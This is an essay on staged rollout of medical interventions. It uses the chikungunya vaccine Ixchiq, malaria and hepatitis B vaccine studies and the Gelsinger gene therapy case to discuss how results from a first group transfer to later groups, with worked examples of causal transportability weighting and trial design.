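Cells infected by a virus release proteins called type I interferons, which slow the virus down until the body can make antibodies against it. Some people carry antibodies that disable their own interferon. In these people, a live vaccine virus might multiply unchecked. This seems to happen in about a third of the rare life-threatening reactions to the yellow fever vaccine.

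*Type I IFN autoantibodies underlie chikungunya live-attenuated vaccine encephalitis* (Gervais, Bastard and colleagues, 2026) reports tests for these antibodies in five people from La Réunion, aged 82 to 88, who had become severely ill around the time of vaccination. All three with encephalitis (brain inflammation) had high levels. The other two had none, and one of them had caught chikungunya naturally before vaccination. In the general population, similar antibodies occur in about 0.2% of people under 70, 1.1% of those in their seventies and 3.4% of those aged 80 and over.

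The evidence comes from three patients on one island. Gervais and colleagues estimate that carrying the antibodies multiplies the odds of encephalitis after vaccination by 553, but the confidence interval runs from 51 to over 75,000. They also estimate that 10 to 20 of the vaccinated people over 65 had similar levels, so most carriers probably came to no serious harm. The antibodies do not explain the illness in patients who did not have encephalitis, and nobody has reported testing the American men for them.

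In the second study, which strengthens the case, Tran and colleagues tested people in Martinique and Brazil who had caught chikungunya from mosquitoes. Seven of the 20 with infections of the brain or spinal cord carried the antibodies, and none of the 225 with mild illness did. If this is right, the same trait makes both the disease and the vaccine more dangerous, so choosing people at high risk from the disease also selects those at high risk from the vaccine.

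Gervais and colleagues recommend testing everyone over 65 before giving them Ixchiq, and a quick blood test exists. On La Réunion, doctors would have had to test about 1,500 older people to avoid one case of encephalitis, and testing would not have prevented the other reactions. People who tested positive would still need protection, because the wild virus is most likely to harm them.

### When harm rises with disease risk

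Suppose that the vaccine's harm isn't fixed, as the net-benefit rule assumes, but that the weakened virus endangers the same people as the wild one, only less often. Let a be a person's chance of catching chikungunya and s the chance that the infection would make that person seriously ill. The vaccine prevents a share e of those illnesses and causes serious illness in a share k × s of the people who take it, where k is small. The net benefit is then

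e × a × s − k × s = s × (e × a − k)

Here s no longer affects whether the vaccine does more good than harm, which depends only on the chance of infection. The value of s determines how much a person gains or loses.

For example, suppose the vaccine prevents 80% of serious illness, and the weakened virus in it is 2% as likely as the wild virus to cause serious illness. Let s be 5% for older people and 0.25% for younger people, to match the twentyfold difference in severity.

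| Chance of infection | Older people, net benefit | Younger people, net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (large epidemic) | +700 | +35 |
| 2.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% (short trip) | −80 | −4 |

*Invented figures, in serious illnesses prevented per 100,000 people vaccinated.*

Vaccinating older people first can be the best policy or the worst, depending on how likely they are to catch chikungunya. They gain the most from the vaccine during an epidemic, but lose the most from it before a short trip, when infection is unlikely.

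The vaccine's harm may rise less steeply with age than the risk from the disease. From worldwide reports up to August 2025, De Sá and colleagues calculated 14.6 serious events per 10,000 doses in people aged 65 and over and 2.1 in younger people, a ratio of about seven, with an interval from 3 to 17.5. If the disease is 20 times as dangerous to older people and the vaccine only seven times, then at the same chance of infection the vaccine has a better ratio of benefit to harm for older people than for younger ones. The ratio of seven is unreliable, because doctors may report illnesses in old and young people differently, and the older recipients on La Réunion were chosen partly for being ill.

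The record on La Réunion is less favourable than the table's first row. If all 180,000 people at increased risk had been 65 or over, the 146 older hospital patients would represent 81 in every 100,000. The true rate was higher, because the 180,000 included younger people with chronic illnesses. By the US estimate, Ixchiq put 68 of every 100,000 older recipients in hospital. So, over the months of the epidemic covered by those figures, the vaccine might have prevented only somewhat more hospital stays than it caused. Lasting protection would improve the balance, as would counting the joint pain that leaves people miserable for months without putting them in hospital, but the frailty of the people vaccinated would worsen it.

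### Why regulators disagreed

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2025 | EMA pauses use at 65 and over |
| 9 May 2025 | US agencies recommend a pause at 60 and over |
| July 2025 | EMA recommends lifting its pause |
| 6 August 2025 | The FDA lifts the US pause and tightens the label |
| 22 August 2025 | The FDA suspends the licence |
| January 2026 | Valneva withdraws its US licence application |
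| February 2026 | Britain limits the vaccine to healthy people aged 18–59 |
| June 2026 | EMA's medicines committee recommends limiting it to people at high risk of infection |
| October 2026 | Britain withdraws the licence |

The agencies reviewed largely the same cases. EMA's *Ixchiq* (2025) describes 28 serious cases, three of them fatal, mostly in people who were over 65 or had several illnesses. EMA concluded that older people might also benefit most, and that doctors should give the vaccine only where the risk of infection was significant, whatever the patient's age. The European Commission made this binding in September. France nevertheless continued to advise against Ixchiq for everyone aged 65 and over.

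In its new label of 6 August, the FDA similarly advised most American travellers against the vaccine because few of them would be exposed to the virus. Sixteen days later it suspended the licence, citing 21 hospital admissions, three deaths, including one from encephalitis that it attributed directly to the vaccine, and the lack of trials confirming any benefit (FDA, 2025). It judged that the benefits did not outweigh the risks "under most plausible scenarios". The 6 August label had already described the fatal encephalitis, so the suspension seems to reflect a less favourable view of the benefit more than a new kind of harm.

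The FDA's conclusion is sound for travellers, since a healthy American going on a two-week holiday is in the bottom row of the table. It is less convincing for someone moving to a place with an epidemic, whom the August label would still have covered. The agency also halted clinical research on the vaccine in the United States after a younger adult who had received Ixchiq and two other vaccines together became seriously ill. epocrates' *Chikungunya vaccine to be withdrawn from U.S. market amid new safety concerns* (2026) reports that the vaccine may have been responsible, but nobody had established the cause. Valneva then withdrew its application.

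Britain also revoked the vaccine's licence, in October 2026. Its regulator, the MHRA (2026), had already ruled out the vaccine in February for people aged 60 and over and for anyone with high blood pressure, heart disease, diabetes or chronic kidney disease. Valneva (2026) disagreed with the decision to revoke the licence, saying the regulator had relied on safety data that were already known. The company did not appeal, because it was selling few doses to British travellers.

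EMA has kept the vaccine on the market but narrowed its use. EMA's *Ixchiq* (2026) gives its committee's proposed wording, which limits the vaccine to people aged 12 and over at high risk of catching chikungunya. Restricting use by exposure fits the calculation above better than restricting it by age, though it leaves doctors to judge how much danger a frail patient can accept.

### Brazil and the case for continued use

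Brazil had 129,123 probable cases of chikungunya and 121 deaths in 2025, according to NovoEste's *Novas vacinas contra chikungunya avançam no Brasil* (2026). Its drug regulator, Anvisa, licensed Ixchiq in April 2025 for adults at increased risk of exposure, with no upper age limit. In 2026 it restricted the vaccine to people aged 18 to 59 and excluded those with weakened immune systems, pregnant women, and people with several chronic illnesses or one that is poorly controlled. Butantan, a public research institute, is running a pilot programme in six states.

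Valneva says more than 61,000 people aged 18 to 59 have received the vaccine in the pilot without any new safety problem. If that means no cases of encephalitis, the true rate in this age group is probably below about 5 per 100,000. The company has an interest in the result, and a pilot that relied on people to report their own reactions could miss some.

The vaccine seems safer at younger ages, so if the campaign in older people on La Réunion had gone well, regulators could have extended it to younger people with some confidence. Its failure is much weaker evidence about the risk to a 30-year-old, and a regulator who treated it as evidence against the vaccine at every age could deny younger Brazilians a useful product. De Sá and colleagues point to a model in which vaccinating people aged 18 to 59 prevents more cases of illness in Brazil than vaccinating any other age group.

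The age limit leaves out the people most likely to die. They would gain indirectly if vaccinated neighbours no longer passed the virus to mosquitoes, but nobody has shown that Ixchiq prevents infection as well as illness. The vaccine's expected benefit is also still inferred from antibody levels. ABC Color's *Vacuna contra el chikunguña mantiene anticuerpos cinco años después* (2026) reports that 94% of 221 adults still had protective levels five years after one dose. Lasting protection matters much more to people who live where the virus circulates year after year than to tourists.

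Older people may soon have a better option. Vimkunya, made by the Danish company Bavarian Nordic, contains particles that resemble the virus but can't multiply. Simone and Lienert, who work for the company, estimate that Americans aged 65 and over bought about 4,300 doses between March and August 2025. There were no reports of serious events in this age group. If Vimkunya were as dangerous as Ixchiq, about 3.5 reports would be expected, and the chance of none would be only 3%. Some of those doses were probably still unused, and passive reporting misses cases, so the comparison is encouraging but not conclusive.

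Vimkunya's protection may be weaker. JCVI's *Chikungunya vaccine in UK travellers* (2026) reports that 87% of people over 65 had an antibody response three weeks after vaccination and 76% had one after six months. No trial has shown that either Vimkunya or Ixchiq prevents the disease. A Brazilian company applied to Anvisa for a licence in June 2026.

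## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares eight interventions. The chikungunya vaccine was unusual in harming the people who received it first. In most of the other cases, the first group did fairly well, and problems arose when doctors treated people unlike them. Elevidys, the gene therapy for muscular dystrophy, is an example of a treatment whose licence starts narrow and widens.

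| Intervention | Why these people went first | Comparison group in the first stage | How researchers tested the next group | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zidovudine | They were close to death from AIDS | Placebo | A placebo trial that ended early, then a longer trial | Little lasting benefit for people without symptoms |
| Idelalisib | Their leukaemia had returned and they were too ill for standard chemotherapy | Placebo | Three randomised trials | More deaths among healthier patients |
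| Catheter heart valves | Surgeons could not operate on them | Usual care | A randomised trial against surgery at each level of risk | Success, with doubts about how long the valves last |
| Elevidys | The data looked best in the youngest boys | Placebo | Protein levels in a small number of patients | Two deaths from liver failure, then a narrower licence |
| Ebola vaccine | They had been near a patient | Rings that waited three weeks | No new test, as the next contacts were in the same position | Good protection |
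| Dengue vaccine | They lived where dengue was common | None in the school programme | Stored blood from earlier trials | Harm to children who had never had dengue |
| AstraZeneca vaccine | Their age put them in danger, and doses were scarce | None in the general rollout | Doctors' reports on younger recipients | Rare clots, more often in younger people |
| Chikungunya vaccine | They were old and had other illnesses | None in the island campaign | The campaign stopped before reaching them | Serious illness in the first group |

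Only the Ebola vaccine's results applied directly to the next people to receive it, and only while the virus stayed the same. Researchers tested the heart valves again in each new group. They tested idelalisib in healthier patients before most such patients could get it, so its harm reached hundreds of people instead of many thousands. Dengvaxia, Elevidys and the AstraZeneca vaccine went into wider use before anyone had run a study able to detect their harms.

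### Five ways a first group misleads

Zidovudine's benefit shrank in healthier people, who had less to lose from the disease and whose virus often became resistant before they fell ill.

Harm can also be greater in healthier or younger recipients. The AstraZeneca vaccine caused clots more often in younger adults, and idelalisib probably caused serious infections more often in patients whom earlier treatment had not weakened.

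The people most at risk from chikungunya were also most at risk from the vaccine, so results from the first group made the vaccine look worse than it would probably have been for younger people. Elevidys may follow the same pattern, since the older patients were both closer to death and more vulnerable to the treatment. But the FDA started with the youngest boys, whose results made the treatment look safer than it was for older patients.

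Implanted heart valves took longer to wear out than the first patients were expected to live, and most of those patients died of something else before their valves could fail.

Dengvaxia prevented so much severe dengue in children who had already had the virus that its good average result hid the extra cases in children who had not.

Longer follow-up would have revealed the resistance to zidovudine, but to solve most of the other problems, researchers need data on different people or a sound way to apply one group's results to another.

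### Carrying a result to a different group

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, treat this as a problem in the logic of cause and effect. Their first example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect at every age. New Yorkers are older on average, so the trial's overall result is wrong for New York. But if people of the same age respond alike in both cities, researchers can combine the trial's results with New York's mix of ages:

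effect in the next group = sum over types x of (effect in people of type x) × (share of the next group who are type x)

Here a "type" is a combination of effect modifiers, such as age and past infection. *A Unified Framework for the Transportability of Population-Level Causal Measures* (2025) gives an equivalent method, which is to average the outcomes in the first group after giving each person the weight

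w(x) = share of the next group who are type x / share of the first group who are type x

For example, suppose 90% of the first group are 70 or older and 10% are aged 50 to 69. A vaccine injures 1 in 100,000 of the older people and 11 in 100,000 of the younger ones, an average of 2 per 100,000. In the next group, 40% are 70 or older and 60% are aged 50 to 69. Each older person in the data gets a weight of 0.4 / 0.9, or 0.44, and each younger person gets 0.6 / 0.1, or 6. The predicted harm rate is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 11 = 7 per 100,000, more than three times the rate in the first group.

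In 2010, the epidemiologists Stephen Cole and Elizabeth Stuart applied this kind of weighting to a 1996 trial of combination HIV drugs. They estimated that the benefit would be about 12% weaker among people who became infected with HIV in the United States in 2006.

The method needs two assumptions, which *Identifying target populations to align with decision-makers’ needs* calls conditional exchangeability and positivity. Conditional exchangeability means that people in the first group respond as people in the next group would, once researchers have matched them on the effect modifiers. To rely on this, researchers must know and have measured the modifiers. Positivity, or overlap, means that every type of person in the next group also appears in the first.

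Exchangeability can fail when researchers use a proxy for the real effect modifier. Pearl and Bareinboim suppose that the Los Angeles researchers recorded language skill instead of age. Skill has no effect on the treatment, but it is correlated with age. If New Yorkers learn the language younger, equally fluent people in the two cities may be of quite different ages, and weighting by fluency gives the wrong answer. The two cities' data could look identical whether the cities differed in age or only in how early people learned the language, so researchers can't tell from statistics alone which correction to make. In the Philippines, region and age were proxies for past dengue infection. In a place with less dengue, children of the same ages would have included many more whom the vaccine could harm.

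Sometimes researchers know the modifier but have measured it only in the trial. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* describes a partial remedy, which is to try a range of plausible values for the next group and see whether the conclusion holds. Flasche and colleagues faced this problem with the Filipino schoolchildren and had to assume what share had never had dengue. A sensitivity analysis can't account for a modifier nobody has thought of, such as the antibodies against interferon that may explain some of the chikungunya vaccine's harm.

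Pearl and Bareinboim show that it is a mistake to weight by a surrogate endpoint, such as a CD4 count or an antibody level, as if it were age. Treatment changes these markers but not age, so surrogate endpoints need a different formula.

They also complain that researchers readily list reasons why a result might not apply elsewhere but seldom state the assumptions under which it would. Researchers look cautious when they list such reasons but invite criticism when they state an assumption. Staged deployment would be easier to judge if regulators stated their assumptions, for instance by specifying how much more often an intervention could harm the next group before they would refuse to widen its use.

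### How different can the next group be?

For the invented vaccine in the opening example, that figure is easy to find. It prevents 16 deaths per 100,000 low-risk people. After a million high-risk people have taken it without harm, the ceiling on their harm rate is 0.3 per 100,000. The low-risk group passes only if its own harm rate is below 16, which is

16 / 0.3 ≈ 53

times the ceiling for the high-risk group.

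A factor of 53 is large compared with the difference between age groups for the AstraZeneca vaccine, whose clots were only about twice as common in people under 50 as in older people, by British regulators' later figures. But the factor falls to about 5 if doctors report only one serious reaction in ten. Some harms in one group also can't be predicted by multiplying the harm seen in another. The dengue vaccine, for example, lowered the risk of severe illness in previously infected children but raised it in the others.

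Overlap makes the condition more precise. If none of n people in the first group comes to harm, the group's average harm rate is probably below 3/n. The worst case for the next group is that any harm falls entirely on the type of person with the largest weight, so the ceiling on the next group's harm rate is

largest weight × 3/n

With a million people in the first group, the low-risk group passes if the largest weight is below 53. If half the low-risk group are in their twenties, people in their twenties must make up at least 0.94% of the first group, or about 9,400 people. If there are only 1,000 of them, the largest weight is 500 and the ceiling is 150 per 100,000, which is far too high to pass. If there are none, calculating the weight means dividing by zero, so the data provide no ceiling.

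This is why a bigger first group doesn't help if it contains nobody like the people who come next. If ten million 80-year-olds received the intervention without harm, the ceiling for 80-year-olds would fall to 0.03 per 100,000, but the ceiling for 25-year-olds would not change. Finding no harm in 18,750 people from the low-risk group would be enough, because 3 / 18,750 is 16 per 100,000.

Trials often lack overlap with the next group to be treated because strict entry rules exclude people who will later want the treatment. *Transportability without positivity* (2023) reviews two common responses. One is to make claims only about the part of the next group that does overlap, which in staged deployment means widening use gradually, for example from people over 65 to people over 60. The other is to leave the trait that lacks overlap out of the weighting, which amounts to assuming that it doesn't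 matter. The paper proposes filling the gap with a simulation built on outside knowledge, but the result then depends on how accurate that knowledge is. *Partially Retargeted Balancing Weights for Causal Effect Estimation Under Positivity Violations* (2025) suggests a compromise that adjusts the definition of the next group only for the traits that lack overlap.

*Towards causally interpretable meta-analysis* (2019) shows that several studies can also together cover a population that none covers alone. The early AstraZeneca rollout did something similar by accident. Britain vaccinated mainly older people and Norway mainly health workers of working age, and doctors needed both countries' records to see how the risk of clots varied with age.

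### A new trial at each step

The surest remedy is to run another randomised trial whenever an intervention moves to a new group, as the makers of the heart valves did. A new trial requires no assumptions about effect modifiers, and it compares the intervention with whatever the new patients would otherwise receive.

A trial in a low-risk group has to be much larger. With 2,000 deaths per 100,000 among unvaccinated high-risk people and 400 among vaccinated ones, a trial needs about 1,500 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In a low-risk group with 20 deaths per 100,000 among unvaccinated people and 4 among vaccinated ones, it needs about 150,000, because the chance of detecting a difference depends on the number of deaths, and deaths are a hundred times rarer.

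About 12 people die for lack of the vaccine in each trial. In the high-risk trial, that is 1.6% of the roughly 735 people who go without it, and in the low-risk trial, it is 0.016% of roughly 73,500. But the low-risk trial needs a hundred times as many volunteers and far more money to show that the vaccine works.

Researchers can make such a trial smaller by counting illness instead of deaths, but the result then doesn't show whether the intervention saves lives. They also need to start the trial before people in the new group can get the intervention from their own doctors. Makena's American trial sites struggled to recruit because the drug was already on sale.

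### A sample from every group

Another remedy is to vaccinate a small random sample of low-risk people while the high-risk group goes first. For the invented vaccine, the sample would need about 18,750 people. If the vaccine's true harm rate in low-risk people were 20 per 100,000, the highest plausible rate given the original trial, and every such injury were fatal, giving it to ten million low-risk people would cause about 2,000 deaths and prevent 1,600. Giving it to the sample would cause about four deaths and prevent three, with only about a 2% chance that nobody in the sample would die from the vaccine. The sample would therefore have an expected net loss of less than one life, and would probably let the health service avoid a net loss of 400.

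The sample measures harm much better than benefit. Among 18,750 unvaccinated low-risk people, only about four would die of the disease, so evidence about the share of deaths the vaccine prevents still has to come from the high-risk group. The sample is best for detecting distinctive harms. To detect an increase in ordinary heart attacks, researchers would need an unvaccinated group too, and a much larger sample. They would also miss harms that take years to develop, unless the high-risk stage lasted that long.

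Recruiting is the weak point of starting with low-risk people, because they usually do better by waiting to see what happens to others. The sample would consist of those willing to go first for somebody else's sake or for money, and they may not be typical. Young health workers are a natural choice because they have their own reasons to want protection, and Norway's early campaign shows how much can be learned from a fairly small number of them.

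### Introducing an intervention in random order

If a country can't supply everyone at once, some people must wait, and officials can draw lots to decide who waits. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge design. It gives them a fair comparison group without denying the intervention to anyone who could otherwise have had it.

The Gambia did this with the hepatitis B vaccine. The virus can cause lifelong liver infection and, decades later, cancer. By the early 1980s researchers knew that the vaccine prevented infection, but not how long protection lasted or whether it prevented cancer. According to *Population-Based Interventions to Reduce the Public Health Burden* (Shimakawa, Lemoine and colleagues, 2014), a trial with a permanent unvaccinated group would have withheld a vaccine that worked, but the vaccine was too expensive and scarce to give to the whole country immediately.

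Seventeen teams vaccinated The Gambia's children. In July 1986 one team, chosen at random, began adding the hepatitis B vaccine to the usual injections for newborns. Another team joined about every three months, and by February 1990 all of them were giving it. Of the 124,577 children in the study, 61,065 received the vaccine.

Shimakawa and colleagues report that the design had more than 70% of the statistical power of simply assigning half the teams to vaccinate. A rough calculation suggests that the loss comes from the steps at which the teams are split unevenly. The information in a comparison between k vaccinating teams and 17 − k others is proportional to k × (17 − k), which is 72 when the teams split 8 to 9 but only 16 when they split 1 to 16. The average over all the steps is 51, or 71% of the value for the best split.

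To identify the children once they had grown up, the researchers took prints of each child's palm and foot, and had nurses inject the tuberculosis vaccine, which leaves a scar, into the left forearm of children who got the hepatitis B vaccine and the right forearm of the others. They also founded a national cancer registry. *Preventing primary liver cancer* (Montesano, 2011) reports that at the age of nine, vaccinated children had 84% fewer infections and 94% fewer chronic ones. About 10% of unvaccinated children were chronic carriers, compared with 1% of vaccinated ones. At those rates, roughly 5,700 of the unvaccinated children had a lasting infection that the vaccine would have prevented. The shortage of vaccine caused most of that harm, since without the study other children would have missed out instead.

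The cancer result has taken much longer. IARC's *The Gambia Hepatitis Intervention Study (GHIS)* (2014), a planning document from the World Health Organization's cancer agency, projected a clear answer by 2017, once about 35 of the unvaccinated had developed liver cancer. It also reported that better scans and tests had ruled out liver cancer in nearly a fifth of the cases the registry would have counted. In 2022, *The Global Impact of Hepatitis B Vaccination on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* noted that the outcome was still unreported. Countries around the world had long since adopted the vaccine, so the study informed policy mainly through its evidence on infection and on whether an African health service could deliver the doses.

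### The malaria vaccine pilots

WHO used random order to settle doubts about safety. RTS,S, the first licensed malaria vaccine, prevented about 40 hospital admissions for malaria per 1,000 children who received four doses in its phase 3 trial. But the trial also produced three unexplained warnings, as *Safety profile of the RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine in infants and children* reports:

- Among the children aged 5 to 17 months at enrolment, 21 in the two vaccine groups developed meningitis, compared with one in the control group, which was half their combined size.
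- In the same children, 43 in the vaccine groups had cerebral malaria, in which the disease affects the brain, compared with 10 in the control group.
- Among girls of all ages in the trial, 2.4% of the vaccinated died, compared with 1.3% of the others.

If the vaccine had no effect on meningitis, a split as lopsided as 21 to 1 would happen in about one in 600 trials. But the investigators examined many conditions, and with enough comparisons some differences will look alarming by chance. The meningitis cases did not cluster in the days after vaccination, and the younger infants in the trial had no such excess.

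The deaths among girls mattered most. Even if the vaccine caused meningitis at the trial's rate, it would have caused about 3 cases and prevented 40 hospital admissions per 1,000 children. But if it killed 11 girls per 1,000, as the trial's figures implied, no plausible benefit could justify giving it to girls.

After the European Medicines Agency's favourable opinion in 2015, WHO recommended large pilots of the RTS,S malaria vaccine instead of general use. *Feasibility, safety, and impact of the RTS,S/AS01E malaria vaccine* (Asante, Mathanga and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. Ghana, Kenya and Malawi chose regions with moderate to high malaria transmission and divided them into 158 areas of about 100,000 people each. A statistician listed ways to split the areas into two well-matched halves, and in each country a community representative picked one at random. In 2019 half the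 areas began offering the vaccine to children from about five months of age, while the other half waited. Because malaria was common in all the areas, the lottery only decided which high-risk children were offered the vaccine first.

The researchers strengthened diagnosis in 18 hospitals and set up a network to report children's deaths across all the areas. They counted deaths from any cause except injury because many children die at home before a doctor has diagnosed them, as a co-author explains in LSHTM's *Expert comment*. According to *Assessing safety in the RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine implementation programme*, the pilots also strengthened the reporting of unexpected reactions and followed a group of vaccinated children to look for rare conditions.

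By April 2021 about 653,000 children had received at least one dose, and none of the three warnings had reappeared:

| Warning from the trial | Rate in early areas divided by rate in waiting areas | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | 0.63 | 0.22 to 1.79 |
| Cerebral malaria | 1.03 | 0.61 to 1.74 |
| Effect on girls' deaths relative to boys' | 1.03 | 0.88 to 1.21 |

About a quarter of eligible children had missed the vaccine, which would make any harm look smaller. But a vaccine that raised the risk of meningitis about tenfold, as the trial suggested, should still have raised the meningitis rate ratio to around 8. The evidence on cerebral malaria was weaker, because Asante and colleagues could not rule out an increase of the size seen in the trial after allowing for the children who missed the vaccine. Hospital admissions for severe malaria fell by 32%, and in October 2021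 WHO recommended the vaccine for children wherever malaria transmission was moderate or high.

The final results came in 2026. According to CIDRAP's *RTS,S malaria vaccine averted 1 in 8 deaths among eligible kids*, 5,576 children of eligible age died in the early areas and 6,152 in the waiting areas, a ratio of 0.91. Among children of other ages, 7,534 died in the early areas and 7,044 in the waiting areas, a ratio of 1.07, so something other than the vaccine must have made deaths more common, or better recorded, in the early areas. Dividing 0.91 by 1.07 to correct for this gives 0.85. The published analysis, which combined the results of the three countries, found a ratio of 0.87, or 13% fewer deaths.

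That result also shows the harm of delaying vaccination in the comparison areas, which NEJM Clinician notes waited until 2022 or later. If vaccination there had also cut deaths by 13%, about 800 more children would have lived. Children in other countries waited too, for the six years between the European opinion and WHO's recommendation. The vaccine was in short supply, so only some of them would have received it after a quicker decision. The pilots nevertheless gave governments good reason to trust the vaccine, and 25 African countries now offer malaria vaccination.

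In 2016, three years before the malaria pilots began, the Philippines started giving Dengvaxia to schoolchildren without a comparison group, despite an unexplained warning from the vaccine's trials. Introducing the vaccine in random order would probably not have been enough to reveal the danger, because the average result would still have hidden the harm to children who had never had dengue. The malaria researchers could analyse girls separately because they knew each child's sex. To analyse never-infected children separately, the health department would have had to test at least a sample of children for past infection before vaccinating them.

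### Lower-risk volunteers first

The opposite policy starts with the people whom the disease threatens least. The best-known case against it is that of Jesse Gelsinger, who died in a gene therapy trial in 1999 at the age of 18. He had a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, an inherited shortage of an enzyme that clears ammonia from the body. Severe forms can kill newborns, but diet and drugs controlled his illness. He volunteered for the trial to help others, and *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* notes that he did not stand to benefit much from it himself.

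The trial aimed to find a safe dose. *Adenoviral Vectors for Gene Therapy of Hereditary Diseases* describes how researchers gave six groups of three or four people a virus carrying the missing gene, infusing it into an artery supplying the liver and raising the dose from group to group. Gelsinger died four days after his infusion. The gene reached only about 1% of the volunteers' liver cells.

The researchers had enrolled stable adults instead of dying babies on ethical advice that the babies' parents could not consent freely. An adult could at least decide for himself. Harm is also easier to recognise in healthier volunteers. When an active 18-year-old dies within days of an infusion, there is little doubt about the cause. If a desperately ill newborn had died, the team might have blamed the disease and treated another baby.

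But by the net-benefit rule, the trial was a bad choice for Gelsinger from the start. His illness was under control, so the treatment could prevent almost nothing, and any serious harm would outweigh the benefit. A baby with the severe form had much more to gain, and there was some reason to hope before the trial because mouse experiments had restored most of the missing enzyme activity. In the trial, however, so little of the gene reached the liver that a baby would have faced the same danger without benefiting.

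If desperation made parents' consent invalid, it would also rule out dangerous heart surgery on dying newborns, yet nobody concludes that surgeons should practise on healthy adults instead. Desperation is a reason to give parents independent advice and plenty of time, and to limit what researchers may offer them. A Japanese team made the opposite choice in a recent first trial of liver-like cells grown from embryonic stem cells. *First-in-human clinical study of an embryonic stem cell product* reports that the team sought newborns with severe disorders of the same family as Gelsinger's, with their parents' consent. The team agreed with the Japanese regulator to start with five patients so that doctors could watch each one closely.

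Consent from a stable adult also has a weakness, since it depends on researchers being candid about a risk that brings the volunteer no benefit. Gelsinger's father, Paul, lost faith in research oversight after learning more about the trial. *Why too much biomedical research is often undeserving of the public’s trust* recounts that he wrote in 2001 that research subjects really want "to be able to trust the system".

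Starting with healthy people still makes sense when the likely harms are mild, appear quickly and go away once the dose is stopped or lowered. Some volunteers in Geneva developed arthritis after an early dose of the Ebola vaccine, which led researchers to lower the dose there. The case for starting with healthy people is weaker for a large single infusion of a virus into the liver, because doctors can't stop the treatment when the first symptoms appear.
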